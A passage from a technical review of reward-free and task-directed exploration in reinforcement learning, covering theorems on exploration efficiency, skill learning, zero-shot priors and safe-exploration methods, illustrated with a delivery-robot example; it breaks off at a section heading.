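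The guarantee requires a class that contains the one-step look-ahead of each of its candidates. RFOLIVE also needs too much computation, in general, to be practical. *Online Sub-Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Kong, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2023) reduces the computation for related algorithms by updating the policy only when the new data are informative enough, and applies the technique to reward-free learning too.

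Chen, Modi and colleagues describe a class of environments with unknown features in which no algorithm can learn from a polynomial number of episodes, even if it knows the reward.

Chen, Mei and Bai (2022), in *Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients*, propose a single coefficient to measure how hard reward-free learning is. It compares the return the agent might still lose with the information exploration gives about which environment the agent is in. They show that a small coefficient is necessary and sufficient for efficient reward-free learning. For a broad family of environments, their bounds for learning with one known reward and for reward-free learning have the same form, but the reward-free bound needs a stronger condition on the environment.

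### Directions that matter to the task

A result from control theory points the other way. Suppose the delivery robot must keep a tray of parcels level as it drives. Its state x is now a list of d measurements, such as the tray's tilt and how fast the tilt is changing, and its input u is a list of motor commands. Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021), in *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems*, study systems that follow the rule

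next x = Ax + Bu + noise,

where the robot does not know the matrices A and B. It explores for T steps in one continuous run, with a limit γ² on the average squared strength of its inputs. It then chooses a fixed controller, which is a rule that sets the input in proportion to the current measurements.

A cost that rises with the square of each measurement and input defines the task, and the robot knows the weight on each from the start. Engineers call this problem the linear quadratic regulator. The aim is to minimise the controller's excess cost, which is its long-run cost minus that of the best controller. Costs incurred during exploration are not counted.

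After enough steps, the excess cost is about

(σ²/T) × trace(M Γ⁻¹).

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, M measures how steeply the cost rises with an error in each entry of A and B, and Γ measures how strongly the robot has explored each direction with its inputs. If the directions don't interact, the trace is a sum of terms c/v, one for each direction, where c is how much an error in that direction raises the cost and v is how much the robot has explored it.

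In an example with ten directions, c = 1 for the first and c = 0.0001 for each of the others, and there is one unit of exploration to divide among them. An equal split gives each direction 0.1, and the sum is about 10. The best split gives 92% to the first direction, and the sum is about 1.2. The equal split therefore needs about eight times as many steps to reach the same excess cost, because it uses most of them on directions that hardly affect the task.

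The robot cannot calculate the best split at the start, because M and Γ depend on the unknown A and B. The algorithm of Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, called TOPLE, improves its plan as it learns:

1. Send random inputs for a short first phase.
2. Estimate A and B from all the data so far.
3. Using these estimates, find the repeating pattern of inputs that makes the trace as small as possible.
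4. Use this pattern for twice as long as the previous phase, then return to step 2.
5. When time runs out, compute the controller that would be best if the estimates were exact.

They prove that no other way of exploring within the same input limit can reduce the excess cost by more than a constant and a logarithmic factor. This holds for the particular system, because their lower bound covers only systems very close to it. The guarantee requires a stable system and a large T. For the linear quadratic regulator, it also includes an error term that grows with d⁵ but shrinks faster than the main term as T increases.

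### How large the saving can be

Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson compare TOPLE with two task-agnostic methods. One minimises the total squared error in A and B, and the other minimises the largest error in any direction. They also compare it with random noise shaped optimally for the task.

In the table, ρ is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step, in the direction where disturbances fade most slowly. The system becomes unstable when ρ reaches 1. Every entry omits constants and a factor of σ²/(γ²T).

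| Method | All measurements behave alike, one dominates the cost | All measurements cost the same, disturbances persist in one |
|---|---|---|
| TOPLE | 1/(1−ρ)⁴ | d²/(1−ρ)² |
| Smallest total squared error | d/(1−ρ)⁴ | d²/(1−ρ)² + d/((1−ρ)²√(1−ρ)) |
| Smallest largest error | d/(1−ρ)⁴ | d²/(1−ρ)² + d/(1−ρ)³ |
| Random noise shaped for the task | d²/(1−ρ)⁴ | 1/(1−ρ)³ + d⁴/(1−ρ) |

In the left-hand example (the paper's Proposition 4.2), the task-agnostic methods favor no single measurement and spread their effort over all d, so their excess cost is d times as high as TOPLE's. Since excess cost falls in proportion to 1/T, a robot with ten measurements would have to explore ten times as long with these methods to match TOPLE.

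In the right-hand example, Proposition 4.1, the saving has no upper limit. Inputs build up in the measurement where disturbances persist, so a small input there is enough to learn about it. The task-agnostic methods therefore put most of their effort into the other measurements, to make all the estimates similarly accurate. TOPLE instead puts most of its effort into the measurement where disturbances persist, because they build up there and cause most of the cost. With ten measurements, the method that minimises the largest error has about twice TOPLE's excess cost at ρ = 0.9 and about 100 times as much at ρ = 0.999.

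These examples were constructed to show a gap, with the noise and cost weights chosen for that purpose, so we can't infer from them how large the saving usually is. In simulations, TOPLE also did better on systems with randomly generated costs.

### Worst cases and particular cases

The theorem that reward-free learning is no harder in linear MDPs is compatible with the theorems about TOPLE, and Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson co-wrote both papers. Suppose a task-directed robot needs 1,000 episodes in a building where every corridor matters to its task, but only 50 in a building where only the east wing matters. A reward-free robot needs 1,000 in both. Each robot needs 1,000 episodes in its worst case, so comparing worst cases shows no saving, but in the second building knowing the task saves 95% of the episodes.

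For a designer who knows the task, the relevant comparison is the one for their particular environment and task. Knowing the task saves many episodes if the task depends on only a few aspects of the environment, and few if it depends on all of them, as with the machine with the dials. The worst-case theorem still matters if the designer must fix the number of episodes before learning anything about the environment, because no saving is then guaranteed.

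A designer who does not know the task cannot calculate M, and so cannot get TOPLE's advantage. Still, in a linear MDP, preparing for every reward takes no more episodes than the hardest single task would, apart from factors of H. Once the task is known, much of the exploration may turn out to have been unnecessary, but the designer could not have known in advance which part.

Many designers have partial knowledge of the task. TOPLE works for any sufficiently smooth cost, so a designer could in principle weight the cost of each possible task by its probability q, add these up, and explore for the weighted sum. The more the tasks differ in what they depend on, the closer this exploration would come to exploring everything equally.

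### Learning while doing the task

Knowing the task does not help much if the robot uses that knowledge mainly to perform well while it learns. Many algorithms aim for low regret, which is the total extra cost during learning compared with using the best controller throughout. In their Proposition 4.3, Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson prove that if an algorithm keeps its regret below R, its final controller must have an excess cost of at least about 1/R, leaving out factors that depend on the system. (R here lies between √T and T.)

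The lowest achievable regret grows with √T, so the final controller's excess cost can then fall no faster than 1/√T. With TOPLE, it falls as 1/T. Ignoring constants, these rates give one thousandth and one millionth after a million steps.

Low-regret algorithms under-explore because their inputs settle into a fixed response. Suppose the robot applies 1 unit of correction for every 2 degrees the tray tilts, and the tilt then halves. If it always responds this way, we can't tell from its log whether the correction worked or the tray was settling anyway. To find out, the robot would occasionally have to give a wrong correction on purpose, which raises its regret.

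Regret still matters if the tray is already carrying someone's parcels. The comparison with TOPLE ignores every parcel that falls off during exploration.

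## Theorems on the best starting point for an unknown task

Besides collecting data, a robot can prepare for an unknown task by learning a behaviour that it later adapts, such as a routine of visits or a set of policies. The best behaviour depends on whether the designer wants to guard against the worst possible task or do well on average over the likely ones.

### Spreading visits evenly

A policy's state distribution d gives the share of time it spends in each state. Maximum-entropy exploration looks for the policy whose state distribution has the highest entropy,

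H(d) = − sum over states s of d(s) log d(s),

where log is the natural logarithm. Entropy is highest when the robot divides its time equally. With 100 rooms, the maximum is log 100, or about 4.605.

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, build up a mixture of policies, from which the robot draws one at the start of each run:

1. Estimate how often the current mixture visits each state.
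2. Set a reward for each state that is higher the less often the mixture visits it.
3. Compute a nearly optimal policy for this reward and add it to the mixture with a small weight.
4. Repeat.

The entropy of the final mixture is provably within a chosen tolerance of the maximum, but a mixture can be close to the maximum and still miss a room. If the robot divides its time equally among only 99 of the 100 rooms, the entropy is log 99, or about 4.595, about 0.01 below the maximum. With a tolerance of 0.02, the algorithm could return this mixture, and the robot's recorded data would be useless for a task in the missing room. To rule this out, the tolerance must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/S, where S is the number of rooms.

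Even exactly maximising entropy can neglect a room that is hard to reach. Suppose the robot spends half of every trip recharging at the dock and the other half in a room of its choice. Ninety-eight rooms are always open, but the archive is open on only one trip in ten, and if the robot tries it and finds it closed, it spends that half of the trip at the dock too. Trying the archive therefore mostly adds time at the dock, where the robot already spends half its time. To maximise entropy, it should try the archive on fewer than one trip in a billion billion.

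Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework*, point out this weakness and propose a different measure,

H_α(d) = log(sum over s of d(s)^α) / (1 − α), with α between 0 and 1.

This measure becomes ordinary entropy as α approaches 1. With a smaller α, it falls more steeply as any state's share approaches zero. At α = 0.5, the robot would try the archive on about one trip in 800. They apply the measure to pairs of states and actions, and prove that data from the policy that exactly maximises it are enough to plan for any reward. Their bound on the number of episodes grows without limit as α approaches 1.

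Another remedy is to maximise the average of log d(s) over all states, which Hazan and colleagues suggest may force more even coverage. The robot would then try the archive on about one trip in 100. Jin and colleagues' S⁵ figure for maximum-entropy exploration applies to this version. They show that a tolerance proportional to 1/S gives good coverage, and they get S⁵ by substituting it into a bound that grows with S² and with the inverse cube of the tolerance. They claim only that this many samples are enough, although Ridel and Cohen cite the result as a requirement.

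### Learning distinguishable skills

An evenly spread routine is good for finding things but is not a good policy for most tasks. Skill learning instead gives the robot a set of different policies, called skills. *Diversity is All You Need* (2018) trains skills to visit different states, so that an observer can tell from the robot's location which skill it is using.

Mutual information measures how much the location reveals:

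I(s; z) = average over skills z of KL(ρ(s given z) ‖ ρ(s)).

Here ρ(s given z) is the state distribution of skill z, and ρ(s) is the average of these distributions over all skills, weighted by how often the robot uses each skill. The KL divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = sum over s of p(s) log(p(s)/q(s)), measures how far distribution p is from distribution q and is zero when they are equal.

Suppose there are three rooms, and the robot can go straight to any of them and stay there. The best set of skills has one for each room, used equally often. The average distribution then assigns each room a probability of one third, and each skill's divergence from it is log 3, or about 1.10. The mutual information can't be higher, because the robot's location has only three possible values.

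### The best start against the worst reward

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, proved that these skills provide the best starting point in a specific sense. The designer chooses a starting state distribution ρ, an adversary then chooses a reward r, and the robot adapts by moving to a new distribution ρ*. The theorem is

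min over ρ, max over r, min over ρ* of [best return for r − return of ρ* + KL(ρ* ‖ ρ)] = max over p(z) of I(s; z).

Return here means the average reward per step. The difference between the two returns is the regret that remains after adapting, and the KL term is the penalty for moving away from the start. On the right, p(z) is the probability of using skill z. The best start is the average state distribution of the skills that maximise mutual information. To follow it, the robot draws a skill at random from p(z) and runs it.

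Maximising mutual information pushes skills apart, and it also makes their average distribution a good starting point by minimising its distance to the furthest policy, much as a company might site a depot to minimise the distance to its furthest customer. The robot can always move all the way to the best policy and have no regret, so its regret plus the distance it moves need never exceed the distance to the furthest policy. The adversary can push this total up to that distance by choosing a reward so steep that stopping short would add more regret than it saves in distance.

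In the example with three rooms, the best start spends a third of the time in each. If the copy room then gives a reward of 1 and the others give none, the robot does best to raise its share of time there to 58%. Its regret is 0.42 and its penalty for moving is 0.12, for a total of about 0.55. As the reward grows, the total approaches log 3 but never exceeds it. If the start instead gave one room half the time and the others a quarter each, the adversary could put a large reward in one of the quarter-time rooms, and the total would approach log 4, or about 1.39.

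### Policies that the skills leave out

A robot could also skip the adaptation and use whichever skill gets the most reward. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this will often fail. Every skill is the best policy for some reward, but for many rewards the best policy is not among the skills.

For example, suppose a robot can follow only these three policies and mixtures of them:

| Policy | Time in copy room | Time in mail room | Time in store room |
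|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the copy room | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Favour the mail room | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Favour the store room | 35% | 35% | 30% |

Mutual information is highest when the robot uses only the policies for the copy room and the mail room, half the time each. Each has a divergence of 0.31 from their average, while the policy for the store room has a divergence of only 0.15 from it, so including that policy would lower the mutual information. If a task then gives reward only in the store room, the better of the two policies gets a third of the maximum reward.

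Except in special cases where many policies are equally far from the average, the algorithm learns at most S different skills, where S is the number of states. Allowing more skills only produces duplicates. With A actions, up to A^S policies might be needed. In a building with 100 states and 4 actions, there are at most 100 skills for up to about 10⁶⁰ policies. Eysenbach and colleagues also show that learning a policy for reaching each state and taking each action there can leave out optimal policies. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues learns similar policies but avoids this problem because it computes a new policy for each reward.

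The positive theorem depends on an idealised form of adaptation, in which the robot moves directly from one state distribution to another and the KL term is the only penalty. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores how the robot would collect data, estimate the distributions and change its policy's parameters. They also assume that skills share no parameters, although in practice one neural network usually produces all the skills.

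The archive with the unreliable door shows how much the assumption of ideal adaptation matters. The theorem's best start would try the archive on only about one trip in 400 trillion, so a real robot would never find it. Yet in the formula, the penalty for moving from this start to a policy that always tries the archive is no larger than the penalty for moving to a policy for an open room.

### When some tasks are likelier than others

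The worst-case start does not use any knowledge the designer has about which tasks are likely. *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2018) compares the two kinds of preparation for tasks in which the agent must find a hidden goal. The agent explores with a fixed policy until it reaches the goal, then returns there in every later episode. If a fraction ρ(s) of its exploratory episodes end in state s, it needs 1/ρ(s) episodes on average to find a goal there.

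An agent that doesn't know how likely each goal is should visit all states equally to minimize its worst-case regret. If it knows the probability p(s) that each state s is the goal, it should visit states in proportion to √p(s). Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019) also derive this square-root rule in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*.

Suppose a parcel is in the east room with probability 16/18 and in each of two west rooms with probability 1/18. The robot checks one room per trip, chosen at random:

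| Share of trips to the east room and to each west room | Average trips needed | Average if the parcel is in the worst room |
|---|---|---|
| Equal: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 | 3 |
| Proportional to probability: 16/18, 1/18, 1/18 | 3 | 18 |
| Proportional to its square root: 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2 | 6 |

Knowing the probabilities saves a third of the trips on average, but if the parcel turns out to be in a west room, the robot needs twice as many trips as with equal visits. The estimated probabilities do not have to be accurate, because the square-root rule with these shares needs fewer trips on average than equal visits whenever the true probability of the east room is above 2/3.

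This analysis assumes the robot does not remember which rooms it has checked. If it did remember, it would check the east room first and need about 1.2 trips on average, compared with 2 if it checked the rooms in random order.

The best start also depends on what adapting involves. With the cost used by Eysenbach and colleagues and a very large reward in one of the three rooms, the best start visits each room in proportion to its probability. Its average cost is about 0.43, against 1.10 for the equal start. In the parcel search, proportional visits were no better on average than equal ones.

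Designers can use partial knowledge of later tasks without calculating an exact optimum. Lee and colleagues train a policy to match a target state distribution that expresses the designer's beliefs about those tasks. Without such beliefs, the target is uniform and the method becomes maximum-entropy exploration. The designer can also give dangerous states a low weight in the target, whatever the task.

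### Priors over reward functions

More recent theory covers agents that must act well as soon as they receive a reward function, with no further training. Such an agent compresses the reward function into a few numbers and runs the policy it has prepared for them. Different reward functions can produce the same numbers and so share a policy, so the designer has to decide which ones to group together.

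*Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) shows how to make this choice to maximize the average return under a prior, which is an assumed distribution of rewards. A white-noise prior draws each state's reward independently, a smooth prior gives neighbouring states similar rewards, and a sparse prior puts rewards in one or a few random states. These priors contain little information about the task, but they lead to very different preparation.

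Suppose the robot can move freely among 100 rooms and must compress the reward into a single number, a weighted sum of the rewards in all the rooms. Under a white-noise or smooth prior, the best choice is to compare the rewards in just two rooms and go to the better one. This gives the highest average return under the prior but ignores the other 98 rooms, so the robot will usually miss the reward if the real task puts it in one random room. Under a prior in which exactly one room has a reward, the number can serve as that room's label, and the robot always goes to the right place. This would not work if many rooms had rewards, because the sum would mix up their labels.

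Ollivier suggests training on a mixture of priors, or penalising policies whose return varies greatly between tasks, but is unsure how much mixing would help. For an unknown task, a prior that looks neutral may therefore be a poor substitute for covering every room.

A method can also favour some tasks without stating a prior. Ollivier proves that VISR, a skill-learning method based on mutual information, comes close to maximising average return under the white-noise prior, although its designers did not derive it for that purpose. Mutual information therefore has both a worst-case and an average-case justification, but the two justifications apply to different versions of the objective and different kinds of adaptation.

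The prior can also come from data. Many methods train on artificial tasks drawn uniformly from the space of compressed rewards. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) instead draws them from behaviour recorded in the environment, so that they reflect what an agent can achieve there. This raised performance by an average of 20%. Compression loses information even with a good prior. According to *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), the resulting policy is guaranteed to be optimal if the reward is an exact weighted sum of the learned features.

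Ollivier's results assume that the agent receives the whole reward function at once. If a user only reacts to what the agent does, the agent has to discover the reward by acting, and the prepared policies can be poor at this because each only maximizes expected reward. In *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) track the agent's uncertainty about the reward and use it to choose among the prepared policies. Their agent can identify a new task in a few episodes. In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot (2026) also uses the pretrained model to generate policies for exploring.

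Ollivier expects meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many stated tasks so that it adapts quickly to similar ones, to be the better choice when the reward is uncertain. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares it with pretraining without rewards and finds that meta-reinforcement learning needs many reward functions before it generalises. Models pretrained without rewards adapt to new rewards in the same environment but fail when the environment changes.

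## Safety arguments and theorems about exploring with and without a task

Most of the theorems so far measure exploration by the number of episodes, without accounting for damage. In a real building, a robot could fall down the stairs and be wrecked or injure someone below, so a designer also has to consider which risks each kind of exploration involves and how often they occur.

### The case for exploring only what the task needs

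A robot with a task enters fewer rooms than one that explores the whole building. If its task involves 10 of the building's 100 rooms and the hazards are scattered at random, it will run into about a tenth as many of them.

A supervisor can also check why a robot with a task explores. The robot tries the courtyard door because an open door would change its route to the east wing. The supervisor can ask whether that is true, how much the shorter route is worth and what could go wrong on the way. A reward-free robot enters each room because it doesn't know that room well yet. That reason applies equally to a stairwell and a corridor, so it doesn't help the supervisor separate worthwhile visits from reckless ones.

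Finally, a task-directed robot has a reason to stop exploring once no finding would change its decision, because the value of information is then zero and even a small risk outweighs it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing at first, but with probability one half it will start to give 1 at some unknown time, probably early. At the first step, there is a 1 in 4 chance that it already gives 1, and trying it once raises the agent's expected average reward from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward is down to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent should stick with the safe 0.5. A failed try here loses only half a unit of reward.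 If it could also destroy the agent, stopping would make sense even sooner.

Reward-free guarantees, by contrast, require coverage of every significant state, including hazardous ones. If the robot in the 100-state building can reliably reach the foot of the stairs at some time step, the coverage guarantee of Jin and colleagues requires it to try each of the four actions there at least once per 8,000 episodes on average, so it must fall at least once per 2,000. Another algorithm might need fewer falls, but it could not avoid them entirely, because someone may later choose a reward for something beyond the stairs, and a robot with no data from there cannot plan for it.

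### Where the case appears in print

This safety case is an inference that joins parts from different papers. Cohen and colleagues come closest to making it. They note that AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward across all computable environments, may at some point decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. They find this reasonable given their own theorem, described below.

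In *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) attribute the power of reward-free learning to the agent's freedom to try any action, and warn that this freedom is often unrealistic or even harmful. They address the problem by adding a safety limit rather than by giving the agent a task.

A method that explores only for a goal comes from Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*. Their robot knows how it moves but not where the obstacles are. At each place it takes a noisy reading of how safe the place is, and because nearby places are similar, the reading also tells it something about its surroundings. The goal-directed version works like this:

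1. Among the places that the data have not ruled out as unsafe, find the best one for the goal.
2. Among the places that the data already certify as safe, find the best one. If it is at least as good as the first, go there and stop.
3. Otherwise, go to the certified place closest to the hoped-for one where the safety reading is still uncertain, take a reading, and start again.

In each step, the robot considers only places from which it could also return. It stops when even the most optimistic estimate for the unexplored area is no better than what it already has. This is the safety case's stopping rule in a form a machine can follow. Two other papers use similar rules. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) extends the known safe area only in the direction an optimistic plan for reaching the goal would take. The agent in *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) samples safe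 points near the uncertified states that look most useful for reaching its target.

Prajapat and colleagues recommend goal-directed exploration because it is efficient. Their robot obeys the same safety constraint with the same probability whether it explores for a goal or maps the whole area, so having a goal does not strengthen the guarantee. A goal can reduce harm only by keeping the robot away from dangers the constraint doesn't cover.

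### Where the case is weak

The argument assumes that the designer has specified the task correctly. Huang and colleagues mention autonomous driving as an application where the reward is hard to specify. A robot that earns reward only for delivered parcels has a good task-related reason to try a shortcut through a laboratory full of glassware. A supervisor who checks that reason could catch the problem only by knowing something that the reward leaves out.

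Some tasks are also too broad for the argument to help, such as "keep the building in good order", which involves almost every room. Prajapat and colleagues prove the same worst-case limit on the number of readings for goal-directed exploration as for exploring everything the robot can safely reach. The robot therefore avoids many places only if its goal depends on a small part of the building.

A third weakness is that a robot may cause an accident because it never learned about a hazard. Suppose the floor of the west wing cannot bear the weight of a fully loaded robot. A robot that has only delivered to the east wing has no information about this floor, so it may drive onto it fully loaded when someone sends it there. Carefully inspecting the west wing beforehand, without a load, might prevent the accident.

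This weakness applies only when damage to the floor is missing from the robot's reward or will matter only for a later task. If the damage would worsen the result of the present task, a task-directed robot has a reason to inspect the floor, because what it learns can change its decision. When the harm will matter only for a later task, whether to inspect early depends on the trade-off described at the start.

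### Agents that must become optimal everywhere

Cohen and colleagues prove that one kind of thorough exploration ends badly. The agent in their theorem acts in a single endless episode, with no guarantee that it can recover from a mistake. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and its environment can be any whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

The agent's value V is its expected future reward, discounted and scaled so that 1 means the maximum reward at every step from now on. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment and with probability 1,

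V(best policy from here) − V(the agent's policy from here) → 0

as time goes on. This is a lenient standard, because "from here" includes wherever the agent has ended up. An agent at the bottom of a pit meets it as long as no policy could do better from the bottom of the pit.

The theorem also needs the No Heaven Assumption, that no way of acting in the true environment brings the value close to 1. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after a certain time, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with even a small fixed probability.

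Now suppose the event is the agent's own destruction. Then either the agent is destroyed, or it reaches a condition in which nothing it could do would destroy it. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They accept that the word doesn't fit a chess program, which never had the ability to destroy itself. But an autopilot or a person who could no longer cause their own destruction by any means would have lost much of their normal capacity to act.

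The proof rests on the "Try Everything" Lemma. Suppose the robot has opened the door to a lift shaft and driven forward five times, surviving each time but gaining nothing. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the real one up to this point, but in which a sixth attempt brings the maximum reward forever. The robot's guarantee covers that environment too, so it must eventually make a sixth attempt. The same reasoning then applies to a seventh. The No Heaven Assumption ensures that the hypothetical reward is always better than what the robot has. The robot therefore keeps trying everything, including whatever might destroy it. If each attempt has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is at most about 1 in 22,000, and it shrinks towards zero as the attempts continue.

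A slightly weaker result holds for agents that become optimal only on average over time. The conclusion also applies to every asymptotically optimal agent known when the paper appeared, even without the No Heaven Assumption.

All these agents have a reward from the start, so the theorem is not evidence that exploring without a task destroys them. They are in danger because they are required to become optimal in every computable environment. AIXI also pursues a reward, but it has no such guarantee of optimality, so it can stop exploring. The theorem also does not apply directly to the reward-free algorithms described earlier, which work in a finite MDP and stop after a finite number of episodes. The two cases are similar, however, in that an agent that must do well in every environment has reason to try everything, much as an agent that must prepare for every reward has reason to visit every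 state it can reach.

The theorem also doesn't bound the time to destruction. Destruction is certain only in the limit, so an agent might first run for as long as anyone needs it.

### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose the more modest goal of doing at least as well as a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, explores only by handing control to the mentor, which might be a person or an existing system that people trust. Otherwise, it takes the actions that maximise expected reward under its current beliefs.

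Mentee starts with a probability for each possible environment and for each policy the mentor might be following. For every length m, it calculates how much it expects these probabilities to change, measured by KL divergence, if the mentor acts for the next m steps. The more it expects to learn per step, the more likely it is to hand over control to the mentor. Because its starting beliefs have finite entropy, it can learn only a finite amount, so the probability of handing over falls to zero. By then its predictions about the mentor's policy are accurate, and if it were doing worse than the mentor, it would notice and change its behaviour.

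Mentee was tested in a 10 × 10 grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than its mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor on only 6.7% of steps.

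The comparison is uneven because only Mentee had help from someone who knew where the traps were, but it does show that a mentor can be useful without being good at the task. The guarantee covers only exploration, so Mentee may still generalise badly and destroy itself while pursuing reward. Its exploration is safe because the mentor chooses the actions. Mentee decides when to explore by how much it expects to learn, whether or not the task needs the information.

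### Exploring without a task under a limit

Researchers in reward-free exploration answer the safety argument by adding a constraint. The agent still explores without a reward, but the environment has a cost function, and the agent must keep its cost below a limit. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) explains that this problem differs from ordinary safe learning because every policy the agent uses during exploration must be safe, not just the final one.

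Early work limited exploration by requiring that the agent be able to return. In a grid world from *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), an agent considers a move east that would prevent its return if an unseen square had one particular height out of five possible ones, so the move is safe with probability 0.8. The agent stays where it is if it must be certain of returning, but moves east if the required probability is low enough.

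*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) used a safety constraint that required an explorer both to avoid dangerous ground and to keep a way back. It tested this on a simulated Mars rover in an area of 120 by 70 metres, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater the rover could not leave. An explorer without the constraint drove over the edge of the crater, and one that moved at random also attempted an unsafe action. The constrained rover explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach. Its only task was to explore, so the constraint alone kept it out of the crater.

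### How SWEET works

Huang and colleagues' SWEET framework combines a constraint with the full reward-free guarantee. The agent knows the cost of every state and action, and its expected total cost in each episode must not exceed a limit τ. It starts with a safe baseline policy whose expected cost is below the limit by at least a known amount κ. Huang and colleagues point out that nobody could guarantee zero violations without any prior information, because the agent couldn't tell which actions are dangerous.

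For the delivery robot, let a fall down the stairs cost 1 and everything else 0. Its expected cost is then its probability of falling in an episode. Suppose the limit is 0.01 and the baseline policy, a slow route along the main corridor, has a probability of 0.002. The version of SWEET for finite MDPs goes through these steps:

1. Run the current policy for an episode and add what happens to the log. The first policy is the baseline.
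2. Estimate the transition probabilities from the log.
3. For each policy π, calculate an upper limit U(π) on how far its estimated return could be from the truth, whatever the reward. U is large for policies that go to places the robot has rarely visited.
4. Certify every policy whose estimated cost plus U(π) is at most τ. Until the log is good enough to place the baseline itself safely below the limit, with half of κ to spare, certify only the baseline.
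5. From the certified policies, choose the one with the largest U, and return to step 1.
6. Stop when the largest U among the certified policies falls below a set threshold.

Suppose the estimated probability of a fall on a route past the stairs is 0.003 and U is 0.02. The sum is 0.023, so the robot may not use this route yet. Once more data reduce U to 0.006, the sum is 0.009 and SWEET certifies the route. The robot always explores where it is most uncertain, as it would without a constraint, but it chooses only from policies that are safe even on a pessimistic reading of the data.

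When someone supplies a reward, the robot computes the best policy that passes the same kind of test. The designer may replace the cost function and the limit at this point. With high probability, the robot never exceeds the limit while exploring, and its final policy is within ε of the best safe policy.

Huang and colleagues also have a version for environments with unknown features. This version sometimes has to take random actions, so it sets aside part of κ for the extra cost they might cause.

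### What zero violation allows

A robot that obeys this constraint may still fall down the stairs. The constraint limits only the expected cost of each episode, so with a limit of 0.01 the robot could fall 10,000 times in a million episodes without violating it.

The reward-free guarantee depends on this allowance. The robot has to be ready for a reward at the foot of the stairs, but it is not allowed to use a policy that always goes there. It can still learn about that place by using a policy that goes there in a small share of episodes and otherwise follows the baseline. The proof shows that if U is small for all such mixed policies, it cannot be very large for the policy that always goes there.

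A stricter limit means smaller doses and more episodes. If Δ is the difference between the limit and the expected cost of the safest possible policy, and only exploration has to be safe, then SWEET needs about

(HS²A/Δ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²) episodes,

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here ε is measured on a scale on which the total reward in an episode is at most 1. Without a constraint, Δ and κ both equal 1, and the bound matches the best earlier one.

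In the 100-state building, reaching an ε of 0.01 on this scale takes about 4 billion episodes without a constraint. If the robot can avoid all risk by staying at the dock, Δ equals the limit, and a lenient limit of 0.5 raises the figure to about 16 billion. A limit of 0.01, with the baseline described above, raises it to about 100 trillion, roughly 25,000 times the unconstrained figure. These are upper bounds, so the actual numbers may be lower. Still, the phrase "nearly no additional" samples in the paper's title fits a robot with plenty of room below its limit much better than one that must almost never fall.

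### Limits at every step

A limit on expected cost also allows a dangerous step to hide behind several harmless ones. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, count each step separately. If c(s) is the cost of state s, their measure of harm is

total violation = sum over all steps of max(c(s) − τ, 0),

so a safe step never cancels an unsafe one. Their agent has no baseline policy and does not know the cost function, but learns the costs from noisy signals as it visits states. They assume only that some policy exists that never enters an unsafe state.

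An agent must avoid both unsafe states and states that look safe but lead to danger. For example, a robot on a wet ramp may slide onto the stairs whatever it does next. The algorithm, SRF-UCRL, works backwards from the last step of the episode. It marks a state as potentially unsafe if every action there might lead to a state it has already marked. The agent then explores wherever its uncertainty is greatest, using only actions that avoid marked states.

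At the start, the agent has marked nothing. It treats a state as safe until the data show otherwise, and so it has to make some mistakes to learn where the danger is. The total violation during exploration is at most about

S²AH² + √(ST),

where T is the total number of steps. The average violation per step shrinks as the agent learns, but the total can still be large. At ε = 0.1, the sample bound for the 100-state building comes to about 44 billion episodes, and the violation bound to more than 10 million units. If a fall counts as nearly one unit, that is one fall in about 4,000 episodes.

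Safety adds little to the number of episodes here. The algorithm builds on one by Kaufmann and colleagues, and its bound has one extra term, which in this building is about a tenth of the original bound. In experiments, the expected violation of its final policy fell to zero, while that of the original algorithm, which ignores safety, did not.

Xiong, Du and Huang also show that knowing the task does not remove the problem. They prove that any algorithm that receives rewards and keeps its regret reasonably low in every environment must have a total violation of at least about √(ST) in some environment. Without a baseline or other prior knowledge, an agent with a task must also discover danger by encountering it.

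### Training a guide where accidents do not matter

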